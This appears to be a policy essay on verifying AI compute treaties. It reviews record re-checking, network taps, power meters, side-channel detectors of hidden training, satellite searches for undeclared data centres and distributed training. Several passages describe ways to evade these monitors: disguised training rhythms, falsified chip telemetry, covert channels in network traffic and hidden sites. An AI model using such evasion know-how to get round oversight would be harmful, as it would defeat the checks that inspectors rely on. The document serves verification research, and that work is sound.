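Inspectors could re-run only a small part of what a large data centre computes. Suppose a share p of its records are false and inspectors check n of them at random. The chance that they find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If inspectors find no false records in n random checks, they can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/n of the records are false. After 300 clean checks, this limit is 1 per cent.

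The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of the records are false, however many records there are.

But treaty limits are amounts of computation, not percentages, and 1 per cent of a large site is a lot of computation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that a cloud provider could use to work out how much computing a customer has received:

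computation = maximum speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

One per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, these chips would perform slightly more than 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. A site that passed 300 random checks could therefore have done enough hidden computation in one month to reach the draft treaty's limit.

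| Random checks without a failure | Share of records that could be false | Equivalent number of H100s, out of 100,000 | Hidden operations possible in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10²³ |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 10²² |

How much this matters depends on the limit the treaty sets. Under the loosest proposed limit, 10²⁷ operations, the same hidden 1 per cent would need about eighty years to complete one forbidden run. At a large reprocessing plant, the 1 per cent uncertainty in the plutonium balance amounts to ten significant quantities a year. That error is hard for nuclear inspectors to reduce, but AI inspectors can reduce theirs by checking more records.

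The number of checks is manageable even for a whole country. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China. If all of them were as powerful as H100s, up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations a month could still be hidden after 300 checks across the country found nothing wrong. About 3,500 such checks would reduce that limit to below 10²⁴. If each record covered one chip for one hour, the chips would produce about 800 million records a month, so inspectors would repeat only a tiny fraction of the work. Each check might require many chips, however, because the chips in a training run depend on one another's results.

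The 3/n rule assumes that there is a record for every chip and every hour, including hours when the chip was supposedly idle, and that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the limit doubles to 6/n.

A record can also be accurate but incomplete. If a chip did its declared work and used its spare time for something else, a re-run of the declared work would still match the record. Inspectors therefore also need to know whether the declared work accounts for everything the chip did.

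### Taps on the network

One approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. A model trained there in secret is of little use elsewhere until its weights leave the site, and people outside can use a model running inside only if its answers reach them. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to be installed on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the operator keeps the full data. Inspectors could later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the declared work to check whether it produces that traffic.

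The device would also remove features of the traffic in which an operator could hide a message. It would have to do this very thoroughly, because an operator could send out a two-terabyte file of weights in a month at about 6 megabits a second, which is 0.006 per cent of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit connection.

Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months, and that data centres with 100,000 or more chips could add such devices to their existing networks. The method also requires guards or cameras to make sure no other cable or transmitter carries data out of the building. It can prevent an operator from extracting the results of a hidden run, but it does not directly stop the run.

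Tapping the traffic between chips would provide more direct evidence, because that traffic includes the numbers used in the computation. Some taps could work with existing chips, but Baker and colleagues think the strongest ones would require new hardware around the chips. Both sides would also have to trust the taps, which would handle some of the operator's most valuable secrets.

### Measuring the amount of computing by its electricity

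Every computation uses energy, so an electricity meter that the data centre's operator cannot tamper with should give some indication of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing such a meter could rule out.

The answer depends on how predictable the energy cost is. In the number format that they assumed for the declared work, the chip used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the data. Its consumption without any declared work varied from about 60 to 101 watts. A single meter reading therefore fits many different amounts of computing. The most hidden work that the energy reading allows is:

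hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed one because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. The calculation deliberately assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work could have used. For this chip, the true maximum lies between the two figures.

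Inspectors can narrow the range if they know more:

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles the AI work measured in the study | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was warmed up and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

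Lowering the figure to 0.34 requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, which they cannot reliably determine with any available method. Without it, re-running the work barely improves on using the meter alone, and the figure stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might eventually detect the clock speed from the chip's radio emissions.

Kimpson and colleagues studied single chips and give no figure for a whole data centre. If their single-chip figure of 0.059 applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the electricity meter could miss about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, fifteen times the draft treaty's limit. An electricity meter is therefore a poor measure of the amount of computing, even under favourable assumptions.

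### Recognising training by its rhythm

Changes in a data centre's electricity use over time also help show what kind of work it is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference doesn't produce this rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

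The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, built a detector for this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They tested it on simulated data because operators keep measurements from whole data centres secret. The rhythm of a real training run drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested, so a search for a fixed frequency soon loses track of it. In the simulation, such a search detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift. The new detector tracks the rhythm as it changes, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

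When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the detector recognised at least 96 per cent of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simple meter is enough if it takes two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm at 46 different settings. The detector still recognised at least 95 per cent of runs at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise they found, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector caught 87 per cent of 200 runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per day. Most of the runs it missed would have escaped however long the test lasted.

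The disguise makes training less efficient. In trials with a small language model on one A100, disguised training took 93 per cent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after the researchers had tuned the settings for both. Another version of the disguise took 267 per cent more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours. Needing nearly twice the compute means using nearly twice as many chips or training for nearly twice as long, which gives inspectors more opportunities to find other evidence. But the model had only 30 million weights, so the extra compute needed for a leading model could be quite different. A government that badly wanted the model might also be willing to use the extra compute.

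The simulation is more reliable for training than for inference, because the training part uses published measurements, while Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real data. Some innocent activities, including certain kinds of bulk inference, have a rhythm similar to that of training. Electricity companies would like data centres to smooth out their swings in power use, and equipment installed for that purpose would weaken the signal unless inspectors placed a meter between it and the chips. If a treaty permits small training runs, the detector can find their rhythm but cannot measure their size.

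### Tests on real chips

Three other studies in 2026 used measurements from real hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work, then 680 more of disguised training.

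Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used once-a-second readings that chips report about themselves, such as temperature, memory use and power. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, using up to eight chips at a time. In both studies, software learned from labelled examples to tell training from other work.

In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* described software that raises an alarm when a chip does anything other than its declared work. Kimpson trained the software only on recordings of declared work, in which a chip ran inference or stood idle. He then tested it on 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200, which included training hidden among declared inference.

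| Study | Source of data | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one real chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
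| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings reported by real chips | 98.2% classified correctly, with some disguised runs included | 43–87% for the hardest disguises |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one real chip | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study used different work, disguises and lengths of recording. For disguised work, the table gives results for disguises that were new to the software, which is the situation inspectors would face if an operator invented one.

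Rahman and Tajdari tested how a contest between inspectors and cheats might develop. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the detector on them. An early version detected as few as 6 per cent of runs using some of the first disguises. After retraining, it detected all the disguises it had learned from and usually most of the unfamiliar ones. The figure of 43–87 per cent comes from the last round, in which the evader could study a copy of the detector. They call this a disaster scenario, but an international agreement would have to allow for it, since a government might well steal the inspectors' software.

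Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the disguise they found hardest to catch to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule based on a distinctive moment in training. They designed the rule after seeing the disguise, so its success is weaker evidence that it would catch new ones. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips at once was easier to recognise, and they detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging because large training runs need thousands of chips.

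An operator who controls the machine can falsify readings from the chip itself. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need protected sensors in the chip, a signed connection to the inspectors and monitoring software that the operator cannot replace. The method is easier to use on a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, because the company controls the machines and can take the readings. However, the company would have to cooperate with its competitors, because a customer could divide a large run among several of them. An external probe avoids the problem of false readings, but inspectors must have physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence at the site.

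All of these experiments were far smaller than a leading company's training run. The model in Kimpson's study, for example, had 168 million weights. The ordinary training runs described in the three hardware studies also do not include reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating trial answers. Developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which may be harder to distinguish from inference.

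### What inspectors can conclude from an alarm

Kimpson's method depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever that work runs, so they at least learn that something is wrong. If the operator includes training in the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training. Mistakes in setting the alarm level can have the same effect. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. They would also have to repeat them on different days, because a monitor using a reference recorded in a few minutes on one day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

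They would also have to test the monitor on known training work. A properly prepared monitor flagged all of it, while one that had silently failed flagged 0.17 per cent of it. The test can still miss a problem, because a corrupted monitor may flag obvious training but not a well-disguised run.

False alarms are a bigger problem at scale than in the laboratory. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, because the test included only 0.475 hours of declared inference. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the rate during inference is probably below 3 ÷ 0.475, or 6.3 an hour. Inspectors could monitor a sample of chips and respond only when many monitors raise alarms together, because a large hidden run would affect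 many chips.

The power meter for a whole site would cause less trouble. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute period means about three false alarms a day. The day-long test, at a rate of 0.1 per cent, would produce about one every three years at each site.

An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. The monitor reacted as strongly to undeclared work unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, as it did to training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. For AI, inspectors could start with the records and re-run the work declared for the chips and minutes in question. They would ask the operator to explain any computing that the declared work did not account for.

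## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can attach meters and repeat computations only in data centres they know about. A government that wanted to break an agreement could put its chips in an undeclared building, as Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria did when they built secret nuclear facilities. Most of the methods that exposed those facilities could also help find a secret data centre.

### How secret nuclear sites came to light

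The first lead to secret nuclear work usually came from people or from intelligence services. In 1991 a defector revealed that Iraq was enriching uranium with giant magnets, and satellite photographs helped inspectors find the equipment after Iraqi crews had moved it. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. In 2009 Western governments announced that Iran had another, inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence services had known about for several years. The lead on Libya came from its purchases. American and British agents were investigating the supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

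Environmental samples could then help show what a site had been for. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007. By the time inspectors arrived the following June, Syria had cleared the ruins and built over them, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium.

A tip about an undeclared data centre would be harder to confirm than one about a nuclear site, because computing doesn't leave particles that inspectors can detect, as handling nuclear material does. Inspectors who arrived after the chips had been removed would find an empty hall with a large electricity supply, and would need records or witnesses to establish what had happened there.

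### Satellite images

The case for optimism about finding undeclared data centres is based on the scale of AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale development needs so much equipment that the equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much outsiders can learn about data centres that nobody is hiding. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented it in late 2025, when it covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Centers* listed 99 sites that can together draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covers 46 per cent of world capacity, but the true share could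 plausibly be from 30 to 79 per cent.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers usually start with a news report, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database, and then search satellite images of the area. A press report that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, led them to buildings that matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

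Researchers can also estimate a site's size from its cooling units. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Any government could use this method alone, because satellite imaging doesn't require permission from the country being observed. But most of the catalogued sites are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits. Some large sites also lack the usual signs. For example, Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack chips more densely.

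Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and has made less effort to find those below 100 megawatts, so a site missing from its catalogue is not necessarily hidden. An intelligence agency with better images and more staff should find more. Thermal images could also help show whether a building is in use. The satellite company SatVu says it can take them by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK.

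### Why smaller sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten analysed how detection changes with the size of a data centre. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach the strictest and loosest proposed limits on a training run, assuming its chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Signs visible from outside | Chance of detection | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
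|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | High, and hiding it would be difficult | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Fairly high, unless someone hides it | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much lower | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very low | 9.5 months | 790 years |

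The sharp drop below about 10,000 chips comes from the cooling. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but must shed 10 megawatts of heat. Operators normally use cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings with less than 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. With 1,000 chips, the operator can use air-cooled chillers, which many ordinary buildings have. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container and need air-conditioning units of a type found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

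Koopmanschap and Barten support this with results from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a small sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This is weak evidence for a limit at exactly 10 megawatts, because the four missed sites drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10. Even a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

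A search of a whole country must also produce few false alarms. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to investigate a thousand buildings that were not data centres. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures from the side, but they need permission to fly over the country, and their pictures also show only the outside of a building.

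These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret data centres with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out. They acknowledge that there is little research on concealment, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect.

Outsiders detect signs of heat and electricity use, so as chips become more efficient, a site that uses too little power to be detected will be able to hold more computing. At Colossus 2, 10,000 H100-equivalents already need only about 8.4 megawatts. If computing per watt keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years.

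Whether undeclared data centres would make an agreement unworkable depends on how much computation it allows per training run. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a secret site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and satellites would probably miss the site. With a limit of 10²⁷, a site would need roughly 100,000 chips to exceed it within a year, and sites that large are the hardest to hide.

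### Electricity, permits and purchases

Data centres use electricity steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators with access to utility records could look for this pattern, but a search for customers using 10 megawatts would also find aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals, as well as cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. A data centre using 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of customers of similar size.

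Getting electricity records requires utilities to cooperate, and a government that was breaking the agreement could stop them. The records would also not show a site that generated its own power. Scher and Thiergart think a government could secretly generate a substantial amount, since some naval reactors already produce hundreds of megawatts. Still, a building that looks ordinary from above may have a suspicious electricity supply, so using both methods leaves fewer candidates than using either alone.

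Public records help find data centres because they need planning approval and, in the United States, often an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. But even lawful projects can be hard to trace to their owners. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that developers work behind obscure holding companies for as long as possible. Meta, for instance, used one called Wildcat LLC.

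Purchase records can show that a country has more chips than it admits to, but not where they are. For China, Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated use of Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and reached 2.8 million. The agreement provides limited reassurance because the colleague already knew the first figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI attributed only 1.12 million chips to China. The estimates count different things, but the gap of about 1.6 million H100-equivalents exceeds the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

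### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A secret data centre needs builders, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might reveal its existence. Scher and Thiergart consider methods that rely on such people highly feasible and think these methods could be ready in less than a year.

A whistleblower programme would give employees a confidential way to report violations, and perhaps a reward. Its effectiveness depends on how many people know about an undeclared site and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 99 per cent with 500 people, 39 per cent with 50, and about 10 per cent with 10. Smaller sites are therefore harder to find by this method too.

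The chances that individual workers will report a site are not independent, because a government can select loyal staff and threaten their families, and then nobody may report anything. Iraq's nuclear programme employed thousands of people, yet inspectors learned how large it was only after Iraq lost a war. A useful reporting programme would have to protect people from their own government, probably by helping them leave the country.

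Interviews put more pressure on people who would not volunteer information. Inspectors could question engineers separately and compare their answers with one another and with company records. The government would have to let inspectors choose whom to question and keep its officials out of the room. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

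Some researchers want inspectors permanently inside AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China send auditors to each other's leading AI laboratories. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, which auditors could examine. The auditors might notice researchers working on an undeclared project even if its chips were elsewhere. They would be less likely to notice a separate government team, unless well-known researchers suddenly stopped coming to work.

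Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept communications without the other country's consent. The traffic between chips during training stays inside the data centre, so interception is more likely to reveal plans, purchases or conversations than the training itself. But other countries cannot easily check an agency's findings. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government wrongly said that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. An agency may also withhold a correct finding to protect its source.

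### Training spread over many sites

If a developer can divide a forbidden training run among many sites instead of using one building, each site may be too small for satellites to recognise. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company linking its own distant data centres and volunteers combining their chips over the internet.

Communication is the obstacle to spreading training across many sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years this way over typical home connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange only the overall change in the weights, in compressed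 form, and average the results.

Distributed training works at moderate scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how strangers trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. About 17 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, and repeated the cycle. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

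Other projects have trained models on weaker equipment and over longer distances. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Each held only one part of the model, so nobody needed a machine large enough for all of it. The network was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion weights trained across four American regions matched one trained in a single data centre.

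The amount of computation in such runs can be estimated by counting six operations for each weight and each token, or piece of text:

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Agora (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Largest runs by leading companies | – | – | More than 10²⁶ |

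Covenant-72B used less than a two-hundredth as much computation as the largest runs, but nearly half of what the strictest proposed limit would allow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, reported no larger model trained on a decentralised network of this kind. The Agora run had 330 contributors but processed only about 170,000 tokens a second, roughly what 22 H100s could do at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. At that rate it would have needed more than three and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

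In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in volunteers' internet-based training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. It does not expect the volunteers to catch up this decade, because they will struggle to assemble enough chips. Dividing the work among sites also makes training less efficient. Using eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5, and a run across 10,000 sites might need six times the compute.

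An agreement with a low limit could become hard to enforce long before then. If training runs conducted over the internet grew 20-fold a year, they would pass 10²⁵ operations about a year after Covenant-72B. Ansari says the sceptics' strongest argument is that large training runs may stop being physically detectable within a decade.

Volunteer projects are easy to notice because they have to recruit strangers. A government that linked its own secret sites would be a greater concern. It could use fast private connections and would already own the chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that companies will build larger single sites first. A government trying to avoid detection might prefer to spread training across several sites.

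Each additional undeclared data centre gives investigators another chance of discovery. If each of ten sites has a 20 per cent chance of being found, and the chances are independent, the probability that investigators find at least one is 89 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it falls to 40 per cent. Once one site is found, inspectors could question its staff and trace its suppliers and network connections to the others.

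The spread of these methods helps explain why Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s by Nvidia's published figures, so even the smallest sites that took part in Covenant-72B would be just above that threshold. Most of Agora's contributors would be far below it.

### Chips made before an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a partial answer to all these difficulties. If inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, secret sites can use only chips made before the agreement. Investigators would then search for a fixed stock of perhaps a million chips, instead of one that grows every year. A secret factory could add to that stock, but for now a factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed.

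This is an advantage over the nuclear case, in which a country with uranium ore and a hidden enrichment plant can keep producing new material. The advantage depends on tracking all the chip factories, including those in China. An early agreement would also be better, because every year without tracking adds chips whose location nobody has recorded.

A hidden stock of chips would shrink as they wore out, but probably not fast enough. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, which is surely too pessimistic, only about 17 per cent of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, 57 per cent of a hidden stock would still work after three years.

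Meanwhile, better algorithms would make each remaining chip more useful. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, the surviving chips could achieve about 15 times as much after three years as the whole stock could at the start. New chips in monitored data centres would improve too, so the hidden chips would fall behind those used by the leading companies. That lag would be enough for a treaty meant to stop a rival from taking the lead, but a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger would still depend on finding the old chips early.

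## Inspecting without giving away secrets

Searching for old chips, metering a data centre and re-running its work all give a rival access to things a government would rather keep secret. According to Daley, inspectors checking a single training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even checking how much compute a building contains could reveal what kind of security systems protect it. A government may therefore refuse inspections even when it is keeping an agreement.

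### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access needed to prove a state's honesty would also help its rival in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why rivals spend heavily on weapons when both would be better off agreeing not to, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look everywhere.

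In one model of arms control, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. The transparency requirement is that detection must be likely enough that the first state would not benefit from arming in secret. The security requirement is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

The full model runs over many rounds, but a single round is enough to see the logic. Let p be the chance of detecting a violation, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss if caught. The monitored state complies if

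p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G, which means p ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose satellites and spies alone would detect a violation with probability s. Inspections raise this to p, but they also reveal secrets, worth c for each unit of added detection. If the agreement is worth D to the monitoring state, it will keep the agreement only if

c × (p − s) ≤ D, which means p ≤ s + D ÷ c

An agreement needs a chance of detection, p, that satisfies both conditions. With the invented values G = 30, L = 20, s = 0.2, c = 50 and D = 15, p must be at least 60 per cent to deter cheating but at most 50 per cent to be safe, so no level of inspection works. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

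| Change | Detection needed | Detection that is safe | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | No |
| Better satellites (s = 0.35) | 60% | 65% | Yes |
| Inspections that reveal less (c = 30) | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Less to gain from cheating (G = 20) | 50% | 50% | Only just |

If satellites alone reached 60 per cent, the parties would need no inspections, as with the first limits on missile silos. If inspections revealed nothing useful, the parties could always raise detection far enough, however tempting cheating was. Coe and Vaynman prove the same result in their full model.

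The trade-off also depends on what an agreement forbids. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on making it into weapons. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. Weapons work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as tests of conventional explosives, so checking a ban on it could take inspectors into many military bases. For AI, counting chips is closer to checking the production ban, while searching a laboratory's training code is closer to checking the weapons ban.

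Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence includes the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but did not limit armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of this arming the trade-off explains.

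### How nuclear inspectors limit what they learn

Nuclear and chemical inspectors use managed access, in which the host may cover equipment, put away documents, switch off screens or limit inspectors to a few rooms they pick at random. The host must still find a way to answer the inspectors' question. This works well when the evidence is a large object or a particle wiped up with a cloth. In a data centre, however, the evidence of a violation and the commercial secret may be in the same file.

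Negotiators of the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles instead narrowed the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. From 1986 the United States proposed intrusive inspections at just one production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, both sides knew this would miss some violations but judged it sufficient and much safer.

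Warheads are harder to inspect because the measurement itself is secret. The gamma rays from a warhead show which isotopes it contains and can reveal parts of its design. Engineers put the detector and a computer behind an information barrier. The computer compares the reading with a stored template, or with agreed criteria such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the inspectors see only a yes or a no. American laboratories built several such systems, including CIVET, which used simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS, which used custom hardware for a single comparison.

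Each side has reason to distrust an inspection device built by the other. The host could add a hidden switch that makes it approve a fake warhead, and the inspectors could add a hidden memory that records the warhead's design. Taking the device apart wouldn't rule out sabotage, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, concludes that three decades of work on jointly trusted electronics for nuclear treaties succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

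In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect warheads without electronics. Neutrons would pass through a warhead into detectors that the host had secretly preloaded with counts. If a genuine warhead would add 600 counts to a detector, the host preloads 400, and the inspectors read 1,000. A genuine warhead produces the same total at every detector, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead, so a host who adjusted one set to suit a fake would risk being caught.

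### Joint tests before a treaty

Rivals have also tested verification equipment together before they agreed on its use. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they could not agree on how to measure an explosion. American officials wanted to put a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements, which did not require foreign equipment beside the bomb.

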